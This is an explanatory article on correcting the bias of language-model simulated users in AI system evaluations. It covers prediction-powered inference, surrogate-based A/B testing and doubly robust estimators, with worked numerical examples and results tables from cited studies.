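A tester can leave an unrealistic simulated user as it is, measure its error on a small number of conversations with people, and correct for that error. *This human study did not involve human subjects* calls this statistical calibration. The more common alternative, "validate-then-simulate", is to trust a simulation in new studies because it matched people in past ones.

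### Why matching past results isn't enough

The paper gives two reasons why a model that matched the results of past studies isn't guaranteed to give correct results in a new one. One is that the model's training data may include the past studies, in which case its accuracy on them would overstate its accuracy on new ones. This is hard to rule out because companies rarely publish the training data of their largest models.

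The other reason is that even small errors can distort a comparison if they differ between the things compared, as they can with two AI systems. The paper cites a demonstration by Egami and others in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, but an analysis based on those labels was still off by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. A researcher would need to know the human results already to rule out such errors.

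The largest comparison the paper reviews covers 156 studies in psychology and management. Language models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant with people. Some of these may be real effects that the human studies were too small to detect. Still, a company could easily see a "significant" improvement in simulation from a change its customers wouldn't notice, especially since a large enough simulated sample makes even a tiny bias significant.

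### The simplest correction

Suppose a company runs its system on 5,000 tasks with a simulated user, and the system succeeds in 78% of them. The company then picks 200 of these tasks at random and has people do them as well. On those 200 tasks, the system succeeds 62% of the time with people and 75% of the time with the simulated user. The simulation is therefore 13 points too high on the shared tasks, and the company subtracts 13 points from the overall score:

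$$78\% + (62\% - 75\%) = 65\%.$$

The simulated score was 3 points lower on the 200 tasks than on the full set, which suggests that these tasks happened to be slightly harder than average. The corrected estimate allows for this, but reporting 62% would not. Unlike reweighting by user traits, the correction also works whether the error comes from the mix of users or from how they respond.

A large bias does no harm here, because the subtraction removes it. The precision of the corrected estimate depends on whether the simulated user and people tend to succeed on the same tasks. The human result alone has a margin of error of 6.7 points. If simulated and human results correlate at 0.7 across tasks, the corrected estimate has a margin of about 5 points. If the correlation is only 0.3, the margin is about 7.5 points, so the company would have done better to use the human result alone.

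### Prediction-powered inference

Statisticians call this kind of correction prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added a weight, $\lambda$, that prevents poor predictions from making the estimate worse:

$$\hat V_H = \bar y_n + \lambda\,(\bar s_N - \bar s_n).$$

$\bar y_n$ is the success rate with people on the $n$ shared tasks, $\bar s_n$ is the simulated success rate on the same tasks, and $\bar s_N$ is the simulated rate on the large set of $N$ tasks. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the simple correction, and setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the human result alone. The best weight depends on how closely simulated and human results vary together, which the tester estimates from the shared tasks. In the example, a correlation of 0.3 gives an estimate of about 63% with a margin of 6.4 points, and a correlation of 0.7 gives about 64% with a margin of 4.9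 points.

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, work out how many human results this saves. With the best weight and unlimited simulation, the required human sample shrinks to

$$\frac{n_{\text{corrected}}}{n_{\text{people only}}} \approx 1 - \rho^2,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between simulated and human results.

| Correlation | Saving | Human conversations needed instead of 1,000 |
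|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 910 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 750 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 510 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 190 |

For pass-or-fail results, this is the most that any method can get out of a given set of simulated scores in a large sample.

High correlations are hard to reach because each result depends partly on chance. Suppose tasks' true success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and the simulated user behaves exactly like people. One simulated run and one human run of the same task have a correlation of 0.33, which reduces the number of human runs needed by 11%. Averaging ten simulated runs per task raises this saving to 28%, and more runs can't raise it above 33%.

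The savings reported so far are small. *This human study did not involve human subjects* describes a study that combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones. The result was as precise as 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.35 between predicted and human decisions. Another project, on social surveys, gained up to 14%. The paper raises the question of whether researchers with enough human data for a stable correction would be just as happy with the human data alone. Many would be if they were estimating a single average score and the correlations were similar to these.

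### Differences between systems

A high correlation for each system doesn't guarantee a saving when the tester compares two of them. Chen and colleagues show that when people try both systems on the same tasks, the saving depends on the correlation between the simulated and human *differences*. A simulated user that is good at predicting which tasks are hard will produce results that correlate well with people's for both system A and system B. But difficulty that affects both systems equally cancels out of the difference between them, and the simulated user may not predict which system does better on which task. The correlation for the difference can also be high when the correlations for each system are modest.

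### What the correction requires

The shared tasks and the large set must come from the same population of tasks. The tester also mustn't use the shared tasks to improve the simulated user. A tester who adjusts the prompt until the simulated user matches people on those 200 tasks, and then uses the same tasks to measure its error, will underestimate the error.

Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the weighted estimate as essentially never worse than one from human data alone, but their proofs concern large samples. With very few human results, the weight is only a rough estimate. *Regression for the Mean* (2024) shows that the method may then fail to reduce the error, depending on how much the predictions vary.

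The standard margin of error also assumes that results are independent, which they aren't if each participant does several tasks, because a person who is patient in one conversation tends to be patient in the others. In *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference*, Broska and Howes (2026) describe an application to television news, where a program identified politicians on screen. The standard 95% intervals contained the true value less than 60% of the time. Their version of the method accounts for results that come in groups, even when only some results in a group have a human label, and could bring that figure back to 95%.

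### Comparing two systems through a surrogate

Prediction-powered inference requires people to use the system being tested. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) ask what a tester must assume to estimate an effect on people from new simulated results and earlier human data. They treat the simulated outcome as a surrogate, a term from medical statistics for a quick measurement, such as blood pressure, that stands in for a slower one, such as survival.

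Let $W$ be the system (A or B), $X$ whatever the tester knows before the conversation, such as the task and the user's traits, $Y_S$ the simulated outcome and $Y_H$ the human one. From earlier cases with both outcomes, the tester estimates a calibration function, which is the average human outcome for each simulated one:

$$\mu(x, y) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y_H \mid X = x,\ Y_S = y\,].$$

Suppose that, in the earlier data, people succeeded on 70% of the tasks where the simulated user succeeded and 40% of those where it failed. In new simulations, A succeeds in 80% of tasks and B in 70%. The calibrated scores are

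$$\text{A: } 0.8 \times 70\% + 0.2 \times 40\% = 64\%, \qquad \text{B: } 0.7 \times 70\% + 0.3 \times 40\% = 61\%.$$

The simulated lead of 10 points becomes a predicted human lead of 3. This prediction requires only a stable relation between the simulated user and people, even if the two don't match. Persson and colleagues break this requirement down into two assumptions.

Surrogacy means that once the tester knows $X$ and the simulated outcome, learning which system produced it gives no further information about the human outcome ($Y_H \perp W \mid X, Y_S$). Comparability means that the calibration function is the same in the earlier data and in the new simulations, and that the earlier data cover the same range of cases. If both hold, the identification theorem gives

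$$V_H(A) - V_H(B) = \mathbb{E}[\,\mu(X, Y_S) \mid W = A\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,\mu(X, Y_S) \mid W = B\,],$$

where both averages on the right come from the new simulations. Surrogacy allows the tester to use one calibration function for both systems, and comparability allows the tester to take it from earlier data.

Surrogacy fails if a system does something that affects people but not the simulated user. Suppose A opens every reply with a joke. This irritates customers with a missing parcel, and some give up, but the simulated user carries on politely. People's success rate with A is 10 points below what the calibration function predicts, whether the simulated user succeeded or failed. A's true score is 54%, so B is 7 points better, although A leads by 3 points on the calibrated scores.

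### Checking the assumptions

Persson and colleagues offer a test that can expose a failure of surrogacy. The tester fits the calibration function on part of the human data and predicts the outcomes in the rest. For each system, the average prediction should equal the average human outcome, apart from chance. If people had used A in 200 of the held-out conversations, the 10-point shortfall would be nearly three standard errors, and the test would reject surrogacy. A rejection can also mean that the calibration function has the wrong shape. Passing shows only that surrogacy may hold for the systems people have used.

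To illustrate this limit, they calibrated on two invented treatments that satisfied surrogacy, then applied the result to a third that did not. The estimate for the new treatment missed the true effect of 0.72 by 0.14, but the estimate for the old pair also missed its true effect of 0.30 by 0.12, so the example doesn't show the contrast very clearly. The argument doesn't depend on this example, because data on old systems can't include people's reactions to something those systems never did, such as telling a particular joke.

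Randomness in the simulated user causes a different problem. If human success depends on how often the simulated user would succeed on a task, a single run is a noisy measurement of that rate. The noise makes the calibration function too flat, which shrinks the estimated difference between systems. In a linear model, the estimate approaches the true difference multiplied by

$$R_K = \frac{\text{signal variance}}{\text{signal variance} + \text{noise variance}/K},$$

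where $K$ is the number of simulated runs averaged for each case. If the noise variance of one run is twice the signal variance, a single run recovers a third of the true difference, five runs recover 71% and ten recover 83%. Persson and colleagues expect five to ten runs to help substantially in practice. Averaging removes only the noise, so a thousand runs with a user who never minds jokes would still miss the irritation.

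They also bound the error from poor overlap between the old and new cases. If $M$ is the largest possible score and $\mathrm{TV}_A$ and $\mathrm{TV}_B$ are the total variation distances between the old and new cases for each system, the calibrated difference can change by at most

$$2M\,(\mathrm{TV}_A + \mathrm{TV}_B).$$

With pass-or-fail scores and a distance of 0.1 for each system, the bound is 40 points. For scores between 0 and 1, the same argument works without the factor of 2, so the bound is 20 points. Both bounds are too loose to support a close comparison.

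### Headlines on Upworthy

Persson and colleagues tried the method on real data from Upworthy, a website that tested headlines on its visitors between 2013 and 2015. They used 417 tests in which one headline was a question and the other was not. GPT-4o-mini predicted each headline's click rate ten times, and the researchers averaged the predictions.

| Estimate | Effect of a question on the click rate (percentage points) | Share of the human effect |
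|---|---|---|
| People | −0.116 | |
| Raw model predictions | −0.045 | 39% |
| Linear calibration | −0.056 | 48% |
| Calibration with gradient-boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% |
| Calibration with a random forest | −0.079 | 68% |

The raw predictions had the right sign but recovered only 39% of the effect. The two flexible methods, the trees and the forest, left a gap small enough to be due to chance, which Persson and colleagues describe as closing it. Even the better method recovered about two-thirds of the effect. The calibrated estimates were hardly more precise than the human estimate.

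A further check used the earlier tests to calibrate predictions for the later ones. The earlier and later cases overlapped so little that the bound on the resulting error was 3.30, which is uninformative because a difference between two click rates can't exceed 1. Yet the actual error from poor overlap was at most 0.013 percentage points. Much of the change over time was a shift in click rates that affected both kinds of headline, so it cancelled out in the comparison.

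### When the human sample is unrepresentative

The people in the small sample may differ from the people the tester cares about. In *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) consider ratings of AI replies from paid raters who differ from the eventual users, see different content and sometimes drop out. A language model also rates every reply while playing a person with given characteristics.

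Their estimator uses two models. A prediction model, $\hat\mu$, estimates the human rating from the rater's characteristics, the content and the language model's rating. A weighting model, $\hat\alpha$, gives more weight to human ratings of kinds that are too rare in the sample. The estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i} \hat\mu_i}_{\text{predictions for the target}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{j} \hat\alpha_j\,(Y_j - \hat\mu_j)}_{\text{weighted errors on the human sample}},$$

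where $N_t$ and $N_s$ are the numbers of cases in the target and the human sample, and raters who dropped out have a weight of zero.

Suppose 80% of the raters are under 40, but only half of the customers are. Among people under 40, 70% are satisfied, and the prediction model also gives 70%. Among older people, 50% are satisfied, but the model predicts 60%. Averaged over customers, its predictions give 65%, while the truth is 60%. The correct weights are 0.625 for younger raters and 2.5 for older ones, so the average weighted error is $0.2 \times 2.5 \times (-10) = -5$ points, and adding it to 65% gives an estimate of 60%. Without weighting, the estimate would be 63%. If the predictions had been right for both groups, the errors would have averaged zero with any weights.

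Statisticians call the method doubly robust because it works if either model is good enough. It can also work when both are imperfect, because the bias depends on the product of their errors. For valid confidence intervals, that product must shrink faster than one over the square root of the sample size.

Some assumptions must hold however good the models are. People with the same recorded characteristics must rate the same content alike in both populations. The human sample must overlap with the target in both raters and content, and every rater must have some chance of finishing. Dropping out must be unrelated to the rating once the tester accounts for the recorded characteristics. This last condition fails if customers leave before the survey because they are annoyed.

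Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on two collections of real conversations, varying the raters, the dropout rate and the quality of the model's ratings. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true average.

| Method | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|
| PPI++ | 0% | 1% |
| RePPI, a later refinement of it | 66% | 40% |
| Doubly robust, weights built from two separate models | 82% | 32% |
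| Doubly robust, weights learned directly | 93% | 86% |

The preferred version, in the last row, is clearly the best, though it falls short of 95% on DICES. In the PRISM test, GPT-5 supplied the "human" ratings, so only DICES used ratings from real people. In most of the tests, the researchers created the language model's ratings by adding controlled errors to the human ones. The method still did better than RePPI when real language models supplied the ratings.

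### From single answers to whole conversations

These methods grew out of work on single predictions and ratings. Persson and colleagues predicted clicks on a headline, and Guerdan and colleagues cut single exchanges out of longer dialogues. In both cases, the person and the model respond to the same input. In a long conversation, they have the same task but soon receive different text because they have sent the system different messages.

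Kirk and colleagues used simulated users in two ways. In one condition, the simulated user read the four conversations a person had held with chat models and ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations with all four models before ranking them. Human data from the first condition can correct the rankings, but the second condition also requires a correction for what the simulated user said.

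A correction measured on human conversations may not apply to simulated ones. Suppose a language-model judge rates human conversations 0.4 points higher than the people in them do. Subtracting 0.4 from its ratings of simulated conversations would be correct only if the judge made the same error on both, and it may be more generous to simulated conversations if they are more polite and orderly. The correction is better suited to a company with 10,000 customer conversations and only 200 customer ratings. The judge can rate all 10,000, and the company can estimate its error from the 200 that customers also rated, provided that those customers are a random sample or the company corrects for who chose to answer.

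With an unreleased system, the tester can treat the whole conversation as a single case. The person and the simulated user get the same task, and the correction uses only the final scores. The method works even if the transcripts don't match at any turn, but if the two conversations drift apart, their scores will be less closely related and the tester will need more human scores. Correcting each turn separately is harder to justify, because small errors can still compound over the conversation.

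The corrected average also doesn't show why conversations fail. In the smaller τ-bench study, the causes differed between simulated users and people.

### Choosing the human sample

The tester should draw tasks at random from the set that the final claim covers. If the tester picks interesting tasks by hand, the correction applies only to those tasks. A tester who wants more hard cases can sample them at a higher, known rate and then give each one proportionally less weight in the estimate.

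In the earlier example, the simulated user succeeded on 78% of 5,000 tasks and failed on 22%. Suppose the company draws 100 tasks from each group, and people succeed on 72% of the tasks where the simulated user succeeded and 40% of the others. The estimated overall success rate for people is $0.78 \times 72\% + 0.22 \times 40\% \approx 65\%$, whereas a plain average of the 200 results would give 56%. The even split makes this estimate less precise than a random draw of 200 tasks would, with a margin of about 7.2 points instead of 6.4, but it includes 100 tasks that the simulated user failed instead of about 44.

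If the goal is to compare systems, people need to use all of them, preferably on the same tasks, because the simulation may overstate one system's performance more than another's. It is also better to recruit many people for a few tasks each than a few people for many. If 50 people do four tasks each, and a fifth of the variation in results comes from differences between people, the 200 conversations give about as much information as 125 conversations with separate people.

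The number of human conversations needed depends on the margin of error the tester will accept. For a success rate near 62% and a margin of 5 points, a test using only people would need about 360 separate conversations. If simulated and human results have a correlation of 0.3, that falls to about 330, and at 0.7 it falls to about 185. Since nobody knows the correlation in advance, it is safer to plan for a low one.

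Persson and colleagues suggest weighing the cost of the human study against the cost of a wrong decision. For example, 200 conversations at $10 each cost $2,000. If releasing the wrong system would cost $1 for each of 100,000 customers, the study pays for itself when it lowers the chance of that mistake by more than 2 percentage points. A human study is worth more when the new system is less like the old ones.

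### A correction for one system applied to the next

The company measured the 13-point error in 200 conversations with the old version, and the error may be different for later versions. If the next version scores 84% in simulation, subtracting 13 points predicts 71% with people, but if that version tells jokes, the error could be 25 points. Zerhoudi's correction for opinion surveys carried over to new countries because much of the error was the same in every country. The error may not be as consistent across AI systems.

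Laudy suggests ways to check whether a simulated user's accuracy under one condition carries over to another. If people have used several old versions, the tester can measure the simulated user's error on each. Errors of 12, 13 and 14 points would be reassuring, while errors of 3, 13 and 25 would show that no single correction works. The tester can also run the simulation on two versions known to work equally well for people. If the simulated scores differ, the simulated user is reacting to something that doesn't matter to people.

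Neither check includes the new version. Persson and colleagues conclude that a simulated comparison is correct "only by assumption", and that these assumptions are hardest to justify for truly new treatments, where simulation would be most useful. They recommend adding a small human study of the new system and using the average prediction error in that study to correct the calibrated estimate. Fifty conversations would expose a large failure. If people succeeded in 55% of them instead of the predicted 71%, the gap would be about 2.5 standard errors, but a true shortfall of 5 points would probably go unnoticed.
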